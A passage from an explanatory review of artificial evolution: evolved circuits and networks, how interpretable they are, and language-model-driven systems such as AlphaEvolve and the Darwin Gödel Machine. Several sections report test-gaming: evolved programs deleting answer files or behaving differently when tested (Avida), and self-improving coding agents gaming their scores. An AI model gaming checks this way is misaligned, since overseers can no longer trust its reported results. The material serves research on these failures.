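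Each generation took about 30 hours on four powerful chips, even though the networks had only two layers of 256 units. That is about 290 generations a year, an eighth as many as Lenski's bacteria go through.

This search did not start from scratch either, since the language model had learned from human writing about reinforcement learning. The same is true of *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (Yu, Gong and colleagues, 2026). The optimiser described in its subtitle as evolved "from zero" began as a simple working template, which language-model agents improved while also editing their own instructions. Yu and colleagues report that the results beat the latest human-designed systems of the same kind. AutoML-Zero remains the better example of evolution finding a learning algorithm without such help, though it worked at a much smaller scale.

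### Does a brain-sized system have a brain's abilities?

The sufficiency claim concerns evolved systems of brain-like complexity. If complexity means the number of parts, it does not guarantee intelligence, because a network with random weights has as many connections as the same network after training. CAM-Brain was planned to have 75 million neurons, as many as 750 fruit flies have, but each was a four-bit counter that added up one-bit signals, and nobody had shown that thousands of modules could work together. Genome length is no better a measure, since the human genome is about average in length for a mammal.

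Size may matter a great deal once the design is right. Zador notes that the human brain apparently uses no basic principle that is missing from a mouse's, and that much of human intelligence seems to come from an enlarged neocortex. Modern humans also appeared very recently in evolutionary terms. This suggests that evolving a brain like a mouse's was the long and difficult part, and that enlarging it was comparatively easy. The argument is plausible, but it rests on one lineage and gives no reason to expect much from enlarging a design that lacks the principles mouse and human brains share.

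An evolved brain would therefore need a compact genome, a way of learning and a world that rewards learning. It might also need a better form of evolution. Hannun (2021), in *The Role of Evolution in Machine Intelligence*, points out that experimenters usually fix how a genome becomes a phenotype, how candidates are scored and how they reproduce, although all of these evolved in nature. He suggests giving a population working versions of each and letting evolution improve them.

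Hannun also suggests that the best compromise is to start such an experiment with a digital equivalent of the first large multicellular organisms. Starting with simple chemistry requires few assumptions but an enormous amount of computation. A more advanced starting point needs less computation, but the designer has to specify more and may get it wrong. Hannun bases his suggestion on his own rough judgement of how complex life was at each stage.

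Even with a good starting point, brain-sized learners would take a lot of computation to evaluate. If a human-sized brain needs $10^{15}$ FLOPS, simulating one twenty-year childhood takes about $6 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP. The computation used to train GPT-6 Astra would be enough for roughly 1,500 childhoods. By comparison, CAM-Brain allowed up to 60,000 evaluations for a single module of about a thousand neurons. For Kimura's $10^8$ bits, the theoretical minimum is 50 million childhoods, which would take about 33,000 times the computation used for GPT-6 Astra.

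## What inspection of evolved circuits and networks finds

De Garis had no idea how his evolved circuits worked, which shows that people can evolve a system without understanding it, but not that nobody could understand it. Finding out how opaque evolved systems are requires inspecting them, which a few researchers have done.

### Thompson's tone detector

The best-known case is a small electronic circuit that Adrian Thompson evolved at the University of Sussex in 1996 and described in *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1997). He used a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip that a computer can rewire by loading new settings into its memory. The chip had 64 rows of 64 cells, each of which could compute a simple logic function of signals from its four neighbours or pass those signals on. Thompson evolved the circuit in a ten-by-ten corner of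 the chip, using a genome of 1,800 bits to set the cells' functions and wiring.

The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone by outputting a steady 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. It had no clock, which would have made this easy, and no components outside the chip, and many people thought the task was impossible. Each cell on the chip reacts within a few nanoseconds, whereas one cycle of the lower tone lasts a millisecond, about 200,000 times as long.

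The population started as 50 random genomes. In each generation the best one survived unchanged, and the other 49 were offspring with an average of 2.7 mutations each. To score a genome, the computer loaded it onto the real chip, played five half-second bursts of each tone in random order, and measured how much the average output voltage differed between the tones. An earlier scoring rule, which checked only whether the voltage was above or below a threshold, had failed because it gave no credit for small improvements.

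| Generation | Output of the best circuit |
|---|---|
| 0 | constant 5 volts, whatever the input |
| 220 | roughly a copy of the input |
| 1,100 | almost steady for the low tone, still a copy for the high tone |
| 1,400 | mostly high for the low tone and mostly low for the high tone, with strange waveforms |
| 2,800 | correct except for rapid glitches during the high tone |
| 4,100 | no visible errors |

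Thompson stopped the run at generation 5,000, after two to three weeks. Five-second evaluations took up nearly all of that time. By then it had tested about 250,000 circuits out of roughly $10^{542}$ possible ones.

Thompson writes that the waveforms produced during evolution would have looked "utterly absurd to a digital designer". A logic gate is a group of transistors that amplifies voltages. Designers treat its output as either on or off, but it can also produce values in between, and the score did not penalize circuits for using them.

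He then traced the wires to find which cells mattered, and found that about half of the cells and connections had no connected path to the output. Next, a program fixed the cells' outputs at constant values one at a time, keeping each change that did no harm, until only 32 cells were left unfixed. Some of these had no connected path to the output, yet fixing their values made the circuit work less well. Fixing one of them severely disrupted the circuit, although its output was not connected to anything. Thompson suggested that these cells affected their neighbours through the power supply or through electromagnetic coupling.

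The circuit also depended on the conditions in which it had evolved. It worked perfectly over the ten-degree temperature range in which it had evolved, but became unreliable when he heated the chip to 43°C or cooled it to 23.5°C. When he loaded it into a different corner of the same chip, its score fell by about 7%. Another member of the final population scored within 0.1% of perfect in the new position, and 100 more generations of evolution restored perfect performance.

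Later work on newer chips found that evolved circuits depended more strongly on the individual chip. Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter (2021), in *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware*, evolved a circuit to produce pulses at a set frequency and then loaded it onto three more chips of the same model. It gave no output on two of them and ran at a completely different frequency on the third. A simple hand-designed oscillator varied by less than 6% across four such chips, so small differences between chips affected the evolved circuit far more. *Evolving Hardware by Direct Bitstream Manipulation of a Modern FPGA* (2022) reports successfully repeating the original tone experiment on a modern chip.

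### How far the explanation got

Thompson and his colleague Paul Layzell analysed the tone detector for months and explained most of it, though people often tell the story as if nobody could. Gordon and Bentley report in *On Evolvable Hardware* that Thompson and Layzell described its workings as "bizarre" and that parts remained unexplained.

Thompson and Layzell first treated the cells as if they were ordinary logic gates, which gave them a circuit diagram with three parts. Two of the parts contained feedback loops, but a high input broke every loop. All the gates in those parts then settled within 20 nanoseconds and did not change again until the input fell. The third part held the output steady.

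The circuit's behavior was puzzling because its output changed only after the input fell, and whether it changed depended on how long the input had been high, which was 500 microseconds for the low tone and 50 for the high one. The circuit responded correctly to a pulse's length within 200 nanoseconds of the pulse ending, although it had apparently been inactive for almost the whole pulse. Measurements of power use and internal signals confirmed this. Neither a digital simulation nor a copy built from separate chips could tell the tones apart.

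The circuit's first ancestor that responded to the tones at all produced an oscillation after each pulse, at one of two frequencies depending on the pulse's length. The first part of the final circuit did much the same, and the other two parts converted the start of that oscillation into a steady output. Thompson and Layzell could simulate this conversion, which depended on precise signal delays. The disconnected cells affected the circuit because they all lay on or beside the paths of those signals and slightly altered the delays.

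They could not work out how the first part retained the length of the pulse. Their best guess was that a tiny electric charge built up or leaked away somewhere in the chip while the gates were not switching. They had ruled out several alternatives, including heat from the circuit itself.

Even so, they could answer the question an engineer would care about most, whether the circuit might suddenly misbehave after months of normal operation. This was very unlikely, because every high pulse reset all the gates to the same state. A partial explanation can thus be enough for some purposes, but this one took months to work out for a circuit with 32 working cells.

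### Evolving circuits that work anywhere

Thompson suspected that selection could also remove the circuit's dependence on one chip and one temperature. He let the final population evolve further on five chips held at the limits of the conditions the circuit should tolerate. According to Gordon and Bentley, some robustness evolved in four cases out of five.

He and Layzell then evolved a new tone detector under varied conditions from the start, and offered it a 6 MHz clock signal that it could use or ignore. Silva and Floriano (2009), in *Evolution of Robustness in an Electronic Design*, a set of student lecture slides, give the scoring rule. The computer tested each circuit on four chips at once, and the worst result counted:

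$$F = \min(E_1, E_2, E_3, E_4)$$

Here $E_c$ is the score on chip $c$, after a penalty for output that flickers during a tone. A circuit that relied on a quirk of one chip would do badly on the others, so its overall score would be low.

The evolved circuit did use the clock. Gordon and Bentley report that its digital simulation behaved exactly as the real circuit did, so the logic diagram contained everything that mattered to its behaviour. Silva and Floriano nevertheless say that nobody can explain exactly why it works. Both accounts can be true, because a simulation predicts what a circuit will do without giving a simple reason for it. But an analyst with a faithful simulation can inspect every signal and repeat any test, which was impossible with the first detector.

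Both detectors evolved on the same type of chip for the same task, but the first relied on an unidentified physical effect, while the second stayed within ordinary digital logic. The second circuit had both a clock and more demanding tests, so comparing the two can't separate the effects of these changes. Still, evolution doesn't have to produce circuits as strange as the first one.

### An oscillator that became a radio

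Layzell also evolved circuits from ten transistors joined by programmable switches. He wanted an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal, with a frequency of 25 kHz. Engineers normally set the frequency with a capacitor, but he provided none. Bird and Layzell describe the results in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications*.

Random networks of transistors hardly ever oscillate, so scores based only on oscillation would have differed too little for selection to work. Layzell therefore also rewarded a strong output signal, even if it was only noise. Ten of the 20 runs produced oscillators within 1% of the target frequency.

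Some other circuits scored well without oscillating steadily. They amplified radio waves from computers elsewhere in the laboratory, which happened to be stable during each two-millisecond test. Metal tracks on the circuit board served as an aerial, and an open switch provided the very high electrical resistance that a receiver needs. Neither the tracks nor the switches were among the components that Layzell had meant to evolve.

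Earlier circuits had depended on other equipment in the room. One type worked only while the oscilloscope used to measure its output was plugged in, because current flowed to earth through it. Layzell confirmed this explanation by simulating the circuit with a resistor in place of the oscilloscope, and the simulated circuit worked. Some of the oscillators stopped when somebody unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench.

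Bird and Layzell could explain how the radio, a failure, worked, but found it hard to establish how the successful oscillators did. Replacing the transistors with nominally identical ones changed the frequency by as much as 30%, and a simulation that included all the expected stray capacitance did not oscillate. The programmable switches almost certainly played a part, but the researchers could not probe inside them.

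They add that constraining evolution can make circuits more transparent but loses any advantage that unconventional designs might have. Their example is the evolved radio, because a simulation would have contained the radio waves only if someone had thought to include them.

### A catalogue of surprises

Researchers who evolve programs and simulated robots have many similar stories. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 of them, mostly first-hand. Four cases illustrate the range.

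In 1994 the computer graphics researcher Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures made of jointed blocks, with small neural networks to move the joints. He scored them by their average speed over ten simulated seconds, expecting them to crawl or walk. They evolved into tall, stiff towers that fell over, and some somersaulted to keep moving. Sims prevented this by letting each creature collapse before its test began. When he selected for swimming, some creatures twitched small body parts so fast that rounding errors in the simulated physics pushed them through the water.

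GenProg, a system that repairs faulty software by evolution, once had to make a program's output match the correct answers stored in a set of files. Suddenly many candidates had perfect scores, although they were plainly still broken. One candidate had deleted the files, and the test gave full marks when there was nothing to compare. (Agents built on language models have also gamed their scores.)

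Kai Olav Ellefsen, Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Clune wanted to evolve networks that could learn which objects were food and which were poison. They reassigned the poisons at random in every generation so that no network could inherit the answer. The best networks had almost no connections and ignored most of their inputs. The experimenters had always presented food and poison alternately, so a network could score perfectly by eating every other object. Presenting the objects in random order solved the problem.

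The fourth case is the most worrying. Charles Ofria, one of the researchers behind the Avida experiments, wanted to stop self-copying programs from evolving to copy themselves faster. His system tested each mutant in isolation and deleted it if it copied faster than its parent. Copying rates stayed level for a while and then rose. The programs had evolved not to copy themselves when they received inputs that occurred only in the test. Ofria changed the test inputs to match those in the main population. Programs then evolved to sometimes skip the tasks that sped up their copying, so a fast program had a fair chance of seeming slow when tested. He finally succeeded by tracking copying rates along each line of descent in the main population. The test had selected for programs that behaved differently when tested, though none intended to deceive. Judging an evolved system by its behaviour alone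 can therefore be misleading.

These cases can't show how often evolution goes wrong, because nobody counted the runs that went as expected. Lehman and colleagues asked for surprising anecdotes, received 90, and chose what they call a "greatest hits" collection.

The researchers worked out what had happened in all four cases, often just by watching the creature or reading the program, so these cases are not good evidence that evolved systems are opaque either. However, the collection may leave out systems that nobody ever understood, since they would probably make poor anecdotes. The researchers were usually surprised by the gap between the fitness function they had written and the one they had meant to write. That is a problem of steering more than of opacity, and it would arise just as much if every evolved program came with a clear explanation.

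### When evolution produces modules

People can explain most engineered systems because engineers build them out of modules. As Thompson describes it, engineers divide a system into parts that they can understand separately, restrict how the parts interact, and repeat the process at higher levels. His tone detector had no such structure, which did not surprise him because nothing in the genome's form favoured it. Two later studies of small networks tested what would make evolution produce modules.

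To measure how modular a network is, researchers divide it into groups and compare the share of connections that lie within groups with the share expected by chance. If $L$ is the number of connections, $l_s$ the number inside group $s$, and $d_s$ the number of connection ends attached to that group, the measure is

$$Q = \sum_s \left[\frac{l_s}{L} - \left(\frac{d_s}{2L}\right)^2\right]$$

Suppose a network has 12 connections, with five inside each of two groups and two between them. Ten of the 12, or 0.83, lie within groups. Chance alone would give 0.5, so $Q$ is 0.83 − 0.5 = 0.33. If only six lay within groups, $Q$ would be zero.

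In 2005 Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon evolved circuits to compute logical functions of four inputs. One goal was to determine whether X differs from Y *and* Z differs from W. Another replaced *and* with *or*. Evolution produced compact but tangled circuits when the goal stayed the same, and modular ones when it switched between the two every 20 generations. In the modular circuits, one module compared X with Y, another compared Z with W, and a third combined the results.

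The reason is that both goals require the same two comparisons. A few mutations in the part that combines the results can adapt a modular circuit from one goal to the other, whereas a tangled circuit needs extensive rewiring. Switching therefore favours modular lineages, which adapt more quickly. Switching between goals with no sub-problems in common did not reliably produce modules. When Kashtan and Alon stopped switching, circuits that had been modular became tangled again.

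Clune, Mouret and Hod Lipson showed in 2013 that modules can also evolve with a single unchanging goal. Their networks had to report whether an eight-pixel image contained a certain kind of pattern in both its left and right halves. Selection for performance alone produced tangled networks. When selection also favoured fewer or shorter connections, many networks divided into a left and a right module. They also adapted faster to new tasks. Connections between the halves contribute little until the final step, so selection against connections tends to eliminate them. Clune and his colleagues suggested that animal brains may be modular partly for this reason, since nerve fibres use energy and take up space.

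In both experiments, the circuits became easy to understand as a by-product of selection for adaptability or economy, without being rewarded for it directly. Experimenters can choose to select for either property, but the benefit is limited because the inside of each module can still be opaque, as it was in CAM-Brain.

Restricting the components can also make evolved circuits readable. Julian Miller and colleagues evolved circuits from ordinary logic gates to add one-bit and two-bit numbers. According to Gordon and Bentley, Miller's team compared the results by eye and worked out the principle the circuits shared, which was that of the ripple adder, a standard design in which each stage passes a carry to the next. The experimenters had not built any hint of this design into the process. A person could use the principle to build larger adders.

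### Two ways to draw a skull

To find out whether evolution makes systems more opaque than training does, researchers have to look inside an evolved network and a trained network that do the same thing, rather than compare evolved circuits with one another. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compared evolved and trained networks that generate the same pictures.

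The evolved networks came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures. Each picture came from a small network called a CPPN, the kind that HyperNEAT uses to set connection weights. Its inputs were a pixel's horizontal and vertical position and its distance from the centre, and its output was the pixel's colour. The site showed a visitor 15 pictures, the visitor picked one or more as parents, and a version of NEAT produced the next 15. Nobody set a target, so a visitor whose picture of an egg mutated into something like a teapot could pursue teapots instead. Most possible networks draw shapeless blobs, but visitors found thousands of interesting pictures, including a slightly lopsided skull.

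Kumar and colleagues rearranged the skull network into regular layers without changing what it computed. They then trained a second network with the same layout, starting from random weights, to match the skull pixel by pixel using gradient descent, and the two pictures look the same.

This set-up has the advantage of allowing complete inspection. Every unit in the network has a value at every pixel, so the researchers could draw each unit's activity as a picture. In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists. The whole network has only 24 distinct patterns, and separate units correspond to the outline of the skull, the eyes, the nose and the mouth. The trained network has many more patterns, most of which look nothing like a skull. Symmetry appears only in its final output, not in any of its 12 inner layers.

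The researchers also varied one weight at a time. In the evolved network, changing a single weight could open and close the mouth or make one eye wink, and the picture usually remained a skull. In the trained network, changing any weight distorted the picture in meaningless ways.

Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's organisation a *fractured entangled representation*. It is fractured because the network stores the same information several times in unconnected pieces, such as one for each side of the face, and entangled because things that should be independent affect one another. They compare it to badly written software that repeats the same logic in many places. They found the same contrast in two other Picbreeder pictures, when the trained network used a more standard type of unit, and when they searched combinations of units for a tidier pattern.

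The result is striking, but the two networks differed in more than whether they were evolved or trained:

| | Evolved network | Trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Target | none | the finished skull |
| Judged by | people choosing what interested them | the error at each pixel |
| Size | started small and grew | full size throughout |
| Changes | random | calculated from the gradient |

Any of these differences could be responsible, but Kumar and colleagues suspect the fixed target. They expect the same disorder from evolutionary algorithms that optimise for one fixed objective, and they accept that gradient descent might produce much less disorder if it pursued novelty instead. They do not claim that Picbreeder's method is better.

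Picbreeder's selection probably favoured orderly networks indirectly. People kept breeding from a picture only if they found something worth choosing among its mutants, so a network whose mutants were all shapeless would soon have been abandoned, however good its own picture was. Kashtan and Alon found something similar with changing goals, where the lineages that lasted were also those that could change usefully. The comparison may also favour evolution, because the target was a picture that an orderly network was already known to draw.

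### From the skull to language models

The skull network is tiny, and its relevance to large models is much less certain. Kumar and colleagues give an example from GPT-3, a 2020 language model. When asked for the total of three pencils, two pens and four erasers, it answered nine in all three trials. When asked about three chickens, two ducks and four geese, it answered ten in all three. They infer that the model used different procedures to add different kinds of object. Six answers to two questions are weak evidence for this, and a single unreliable procedure could also have produced them.

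They acknowledge that such errors can disappear as models grow, but argue that the disorder inside may remain, because the network trained to draw the skull also produces a perfect image despite its internal disorder. This is possible, but it means that good behaviour can't count against their hypothesis. Researchers would have to test it by examining the insides of large models, which is harder because a language model has no unit whose responses can all be shown in one picture.

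*Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) accepts the hypothesis and states it more formally. Two networks can show the same observed behavior and still differ when somebody intervenes on them. The skulls, for example, look the same until someone alters a weight. This clarifies what to test but adds no evidence that large models are disordered.

The disorder inside the trained network makes it harder to explain, though this doesn't matter to someone who only wants a correct picture of a skull. Analysts often explain a system by changing one part and seeing what happens. In the evolved network, such a change often has an effect that a person can name, which isn't true of the trained network.

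### Is evolution more opaque than training?

The skull comparison is the most direct evidence on this question, and it favours evolution, but the evolution it examined used human judges and had no target. Much of the evolution that people propose as a route to AGI would be different. Evolution strategies, for example, work much like a noisier gradient descent, so there is no reason to expect their networks to be either easier or much harder to understand than those trained by gradient descent.

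The evidence from circuits is also inconclusive. Gordon and Bentley say that evolved circuits in which signals can travel only forwards are often easier to understand than neural networks. Thompson's first detector was so hard to explain because of its many feedback loops and the unknown physical effect.

Evolution does carry a greater risk of opacity than gradient descent in one respect. Gradient descent requires a mathematical description of how the output depends on each parameter, so developers always have a complete description of what they are training, even if they can't interpret it. Evolution needs only a score, so it can exploit things that nobody has described, such as stray charge in a chip or a computer across the room. An analyst of such a system therefore doesn't start with a full list of its parts.

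This risk largely disappears when evolution takes place in software. A researcher can then copy an evolved network exactly, record every signal and repeat every test, as with a trained network. Faults in a simulator can still matter, as Sims's swimmers showed, but researchers can read the simulator's code.

Opacity therefore depends less on whether a system evolved than on what was selected and what the system could use. Varied test conditions, changing goals that share parts, and a penalty on connections can all make evolved systems easier to explain. Experimenters have to add these pressures deliberately, and may lose some unconventional solutions as a result. It is also unclear how far the benefits would extend to larger systems. The evolved systems that researchers have explained well are extremely small, and a brain-sized network made of tidy modules could still have too many modules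 for anyone to follow.

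## Evolution with language models proposing the changes

Random changes usually break a working program, but a language model trained on human code can propose sensible edits. People can usually read the resulting programs. Yu and colleagues trace the idea to *Evolution through Large Models*, in which Joel Lehman and others used such a model as the mutation operator, the part of an evolutionary algorithm that produces changed copies. Google DeepMind's FunSearch followed in 2023, and the company describes it as the first demonstration that language models could help discover new, provably correct knowledge about an open scientific problem (Google DeepMind, 2025).

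### A loop with a model in it

FunSearch's successor is the best-known system of this kind. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, explain how it works. The user supplies a complete program, which can be very crude, and marks the parts that may change. The user also writes the fitness function, here called an evaluator, which can return several scores. AlphaEvolve then repeats these steps:

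1. It picks a parent from an archive of earlier programs, and a few other programs as examples.
2. It assembles a prompt, the text that the language model will receive. This contains the programs, their scores and output, instructions, and any background the user has added, such as equations or papers.
3. The model returns edits, each consisting of a passage from the parent and its replacement.
4. AlphaEvolve applies the edits and runs the evaluator on the new program.
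5. It stores promising programs in the archive with their scores.

In one example, the parent is a program that trains a small network to classify images. The language model writes that a larger network could learn more complex features, then adds three blocks to the existing three and switches to a training method that discourages large weights. Random mutation would be very unlikely to produce this change, because the new blocks are useful only if they fit together and match the rest of the code.

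The prompt can also give the language model a candidate's output and error messages along with its fitness score, whereas selection in Valiant's parity problem had only the score.

The archive preserves variety by keeping several partly separate populations and good programs of different kinds. Novikov and colleagues found that scoring programs in several ways often improved results even when only one score mattered. They suggest that programs good at different things give the model more varied examples.

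| | FunSearch | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| What evolves | one function of up to 10 to 20 lines | a whole file, up to hundreds of lines |
| Evaluation | at most 20 minutes on one processor | can take hours on many specialised chips |
| Samples from the language model | millions | thousands |
| Effect of a stronger model | none | better results |

### AlphaEvolve's results

The most famous result is AlphaEvolve's method for multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The ordinary method takes 64. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2 × 2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight, and applying it twice handles the 4 × 4 case with 49. Some earlier methods used fewer than 49, but unlike AlphaEvolve's, they can't be applied repeatedly to multiply larger matrices. For complex matrices with 4,096 rows and columns, AlphaEvolve's method would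 take about 12% fewer multiplications than Strassen's. It has no advantage for real numbers, because multiplying two complex numbers takes at least three multiplications of real numbers.

AlphaEvolve started with a standard program that searches for such methods by gradient descent, and evolved that program rather than the method itself. The evaluator scored each program by the fewest multiplications in any method it found, and by how many of its random starts reached that number, so a program could improve its score before it broke any record. To make the results exact, the evaluator rounded every number in them to the nearest whole or half number. The successful program took 15 mutations to evolve. Novikov and colleagues improved the best known results for 14 of the matrix sizes they tried.

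AlphaEvolve was also tested on more than 50 open problems that ask for an object with some extreme property, such as the densest packing of shapes. It matched the best known object in about 75% of cases and beat it in about 20%. In 11 dimensions, for example, it found a way for 593 spheres to touch a central sphere of the same size without overlapping, one more than the previous record. Here too it evolved search programs, each of which typically had a fixed time, such as 1,000 seconds, to improve on the best object so far. Early programs made large gains from a poor start, and later ones were better at fine adjustments.

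Many of these improvements are small, and people contributed a good deal to them. The mathematicians Javier Gómez-Serrano and Terence Tao suggested most of the problems and advised on how to present them to AlphaEvolve. But the results are unusually reliable, because a checker can verify each new object however it was found.

At Google, AlphaEvolve evolved a rule for assigning computing jobs to machines. Let $c$ be the share of a machine's free processor capacity that a job would use, and $m$ the share of its free memory. The machine's score is

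$$-\left(c + m + \frac{m}{c} + \frac{c}{m}\right)$$

and the job goes to the machine with the highest score, subject to other objectives. If a job would use half of both resources on machine A, the score is −(0.5 + 0.5 + 1 + 1) = −3. If it would use half the processor capacity but only a tenth of the memory on machine B, the score is −5.8. The rule therefore prefers A. On B, the job could contribute to a shortage of processors that leaves free memory unusable. Google deployed the rule across all its data centres, where it recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources.

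AlphaEvolve also sped up an operation used in training Google's Gemini models by 23%, which cut their total training time by 1%. AlphaEvolve did this in days, while engineers would have needed months. It made another operation, used in running models, 32% faster.

*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) reports that researchers have since used AlphaEvolve to prove new limits on how well any efficient algorithm can approximate the answers to certain problems, including a version of finding the shortest route through a set of cities. In 2026, Tamulevičius, an engineer at Google, announced that AlphaEvolve was generally available to the company's cloud customers. The method does not depend on Google's system. *CodeEvolve* (2025) describes an open-source alternative that matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmarks.

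### Agents that rewrite their own code

AlphaEvolve improves programs that a user gives it. The Darwin Gödel Machine improves coding agents, programs that use a language model to write and run code, by having them edit their own code. It is named after Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that would rewrite itself only after proving that the change was beneficial. Such proofs are impossible in practice, so Zhang, Hu and colleagues tested each change instead (*Darwin Gödel Machine*, 2025).

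The archive started with one simple agent, built around the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet, that could run commands and edit files. At each step, the system chooses a parent from the archive, and another language model examines records of the parent's failures and proposes one general improvement. The parent then makes that change to a copy of its own code. If the new agent can still edit code, it joins the archive.

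A parent's chance of selection is proportional to

$$w = \frac{1}{1+e^{-10(\alpha-0.5)}} \times \frac{1}{1+n}$$

where $\alpha$ is the share of test tasks it solves and $n$ is the number of working children it already has. In an archive of three agents, the chances might be:

| Agent | Tasks solved | Working children | Weight | Chance of selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 4 | 0.10 | 35% |
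| B | 40% | 1 | 0.13 | 48% |
| C | 20% | 0 | 0.05 | 17% |

The best agent is not the likeliest parent, because it has already had several chances, and even the worst has some chance.

Zhang and colleagues tested the agents on two benchmarks: SWE-bench, in which an agent must fix real faults in open-source software, and Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages. After 80 steps, the score on SWE-bench had risen from 20% to 50%, close to the 51% scored by the best verified open-source agent designed by people. On the full Polyglot benchmark, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents had given themselves better editing tools and begun to make several attempts at a task and choose the best.

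The researchers then removed parts of the method to see which mattered. For Polyglot, these comparisons use a subset of 50 tasks:

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full method | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Starting agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Best agent is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| No archive, newest working agent is always the parent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

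Self-improvement helped but was not the main source of the gains, since more than half of the improvement remained when the starting agent made every edit. Without the archive, the agents barely improved. On SWE-bench, two ancestors of the best agent scored worse than their parents, much as a harmful mutation preceded EQU in Avida. A method that always built on the best agent so far would probably have abandoned that line.

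Evidence that the improvements generalize is mixed. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the model inside the agents with the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the starting agent scored 19.0% on SWE-bench and the evolved one 59.5%. On Polyglot, with the same replacement, the starting agent scored 35.6% and the evolved one 36.8%, so evolution added almost nothing. In a separate experiment, one agent earned a perfect score without fixing the problem the score was meant to measure.

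### Sharing experience, improving the improver, replacing the judge

Agents on different branches of the Darwin Gödel Machine's family tree can't learn from one another. Weng, Antoniades and colleagues (2026), in *Group-Evolving Agents*, therefore made a group the unit of evolution. The system picks two parents that perform well and solve different tasks. Each parent receives the code changes and test records of both, then produces a child. This is similar to crossover, except that a language model decides what to combine.

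With the same number of agents, their method scored 71.0% on SWE-bench and 88.3% on Polyglot, while a version of the Darwin Gödel Machine scored 56.7% and 68.3%. Both methods used the same models, so this is evidence that sharing helps. The total gain on SWE-bench, from 20%, is less informative because the researchers switched to a stronger model for the last third of the run. The best human-designed agents scored 71.8% on SWE-bench and 52.0% on Polyglot, but they used a different model.

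The Darwin Gödel Machine also has a fixed procedure for proposing improvements, which people wrote for coding. This works because an agent that gets better at coding also gets better at editing itself, but an agent that gets better at reviewing papers may not. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperagents*, put the part that does the task and the part that proposes improvements in one program that can edit both. Its score at predicting whether conferences had accepted research papers rose from zero to 71%, though the starting agent scored zero only because it gave its answers in the wrong format. The Darwin Gödel Machine reached 59% after people had adapted it to the task, and the difference between the two systems could be due to chance.

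The more important test was whether the improver itself had improved. Zhang and colleagues took improvers that had evolved on paper reviewing and on designing rewards for robots, froze them, and applied them to the new task of grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. In 50 steps, the frozen improvers produced agents with a typical score of 63%, while the original improver's agents scored zero. The evolved improvers had added records of past results and notes on what to try next, which are useful for any task.

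This is good evidence that skill at improving programs can transfer, but not that improvement accelerates. When the researchers let the improver keep changing and ran the system for 200 steps, it reached 64% when it started with evolved agents and 61% when it started from scratch, a difference that could also be due to chance. In these experiments, the earlier evolution gave a head start that had mostly disappeared by the end.

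All these systems rely on a fixed test. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which the evaluators evolve too. The search is divided into periods, and a single evaluator judges all the agents throughout each one. Meanwhile, rival evaluators are tested on examples whose correct judgements are already known, often from human labels. At the end of the period, a rival replaces the current evaluator only if it does better on those examples. The system then deletes the old evaluator's scores, because they can't be compared with the new one's.

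Its method of choosing parents comes from the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which favours agents whose descendants do well, even if their own scores are unremarkable. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) places the Huxley-Gödel Machine in the same family.

Iacob and colleagues evolved agents around GPT-6 Astra and tested them on DeepSWE, a set of long software engineering tasks. With the model set to low reasoning effort, their agent passed 82.1% of unseen tasks, compared with 75.0% for an agent evolved with a fixed evaluator. These percentages fit a total of 112 attempts, so the difference may be only eight attempts.

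An evolved evaluator may be more useful where no automatic test exists, as in writing research papers. At similar cost, a panel of four AI reviewers accepted 38.8% of papers from a writer that evolved together with its reviewer and 21.8% from one that evolved with a fixed reviewer. No person judged these papers. One of the four reviewers came from the same search as the co-evolved writer, but the other three also preferred that writer.

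The experiment also exposed a bias in the fixed reviewer, which accepted AI-written papers at 1.4 to 1.9 times the rate of human-written ones. When Iacob and colleagues rewarded new reviewers for rejecting AI-written papers that earlier reviewers had accepted, they got a reviewer that accepted both kinds at similar rates.

### Fewer and slower steps

These searches are extremely slow by the standards of simple evolution:

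| Search | Candidates in a run | Time per candidate |
|---|---|---|
| AutoML-Zero | 90 billion to 4 trillion | 0.1 to 0.5 milliseconds on one core |
| Thompson's tone detector | 250,000 | 5 seconds |
| FunSearch | millions | up to 20 minutes on one processor |
| AlphaEvolve | thousands | up to about 100 hours of computing, shared among machines |
| Darwin Gödel Machine on SWE-bench | 80 | about 8 hours |

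The Darwin Gödel Machine's run took two weeks, handling two agents at a time, and cost about $22,000, or $275 per agent. Testing one agent on 60 tasks cost about $350, so evaluation probably accounted for most of the cost, though agents that failed an early check took fewer tests. A single core running AutoML-Zero could have tested up to 300 million programs in the eight hours that one agent took.

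The slower search can still do better because good candidates are far more common than in AutoML-Zero. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, 51% of the edits produced an agent that could still edit code, and 80 attempts were enough to more than double the score. The most useful modern form of artificial evolution therefore mostly lacks the speed advantage claimed for artificial evolution in general.

Developers can shorten the wait by running more tests at once and by rejecting weak candidates early. AlphaEvolve does both. But an edit that builds on an earlier one still has to wait for it, and agents that take on longer tasks will take longer to evaluate unless they also work faster.

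### How much of the work evolution does

Selection contributed very little information to the Darwin Gödel Machine's final agent. Choosing one parent from at most 80 agents provides at most 6.3 bits, so 80 choices provide at most about 60 bytes. The changes to the agent's code are hundreds of lines long. Almost everything in those changes came from the test records given to the language models and from the models themselves, which had learned from human writing.

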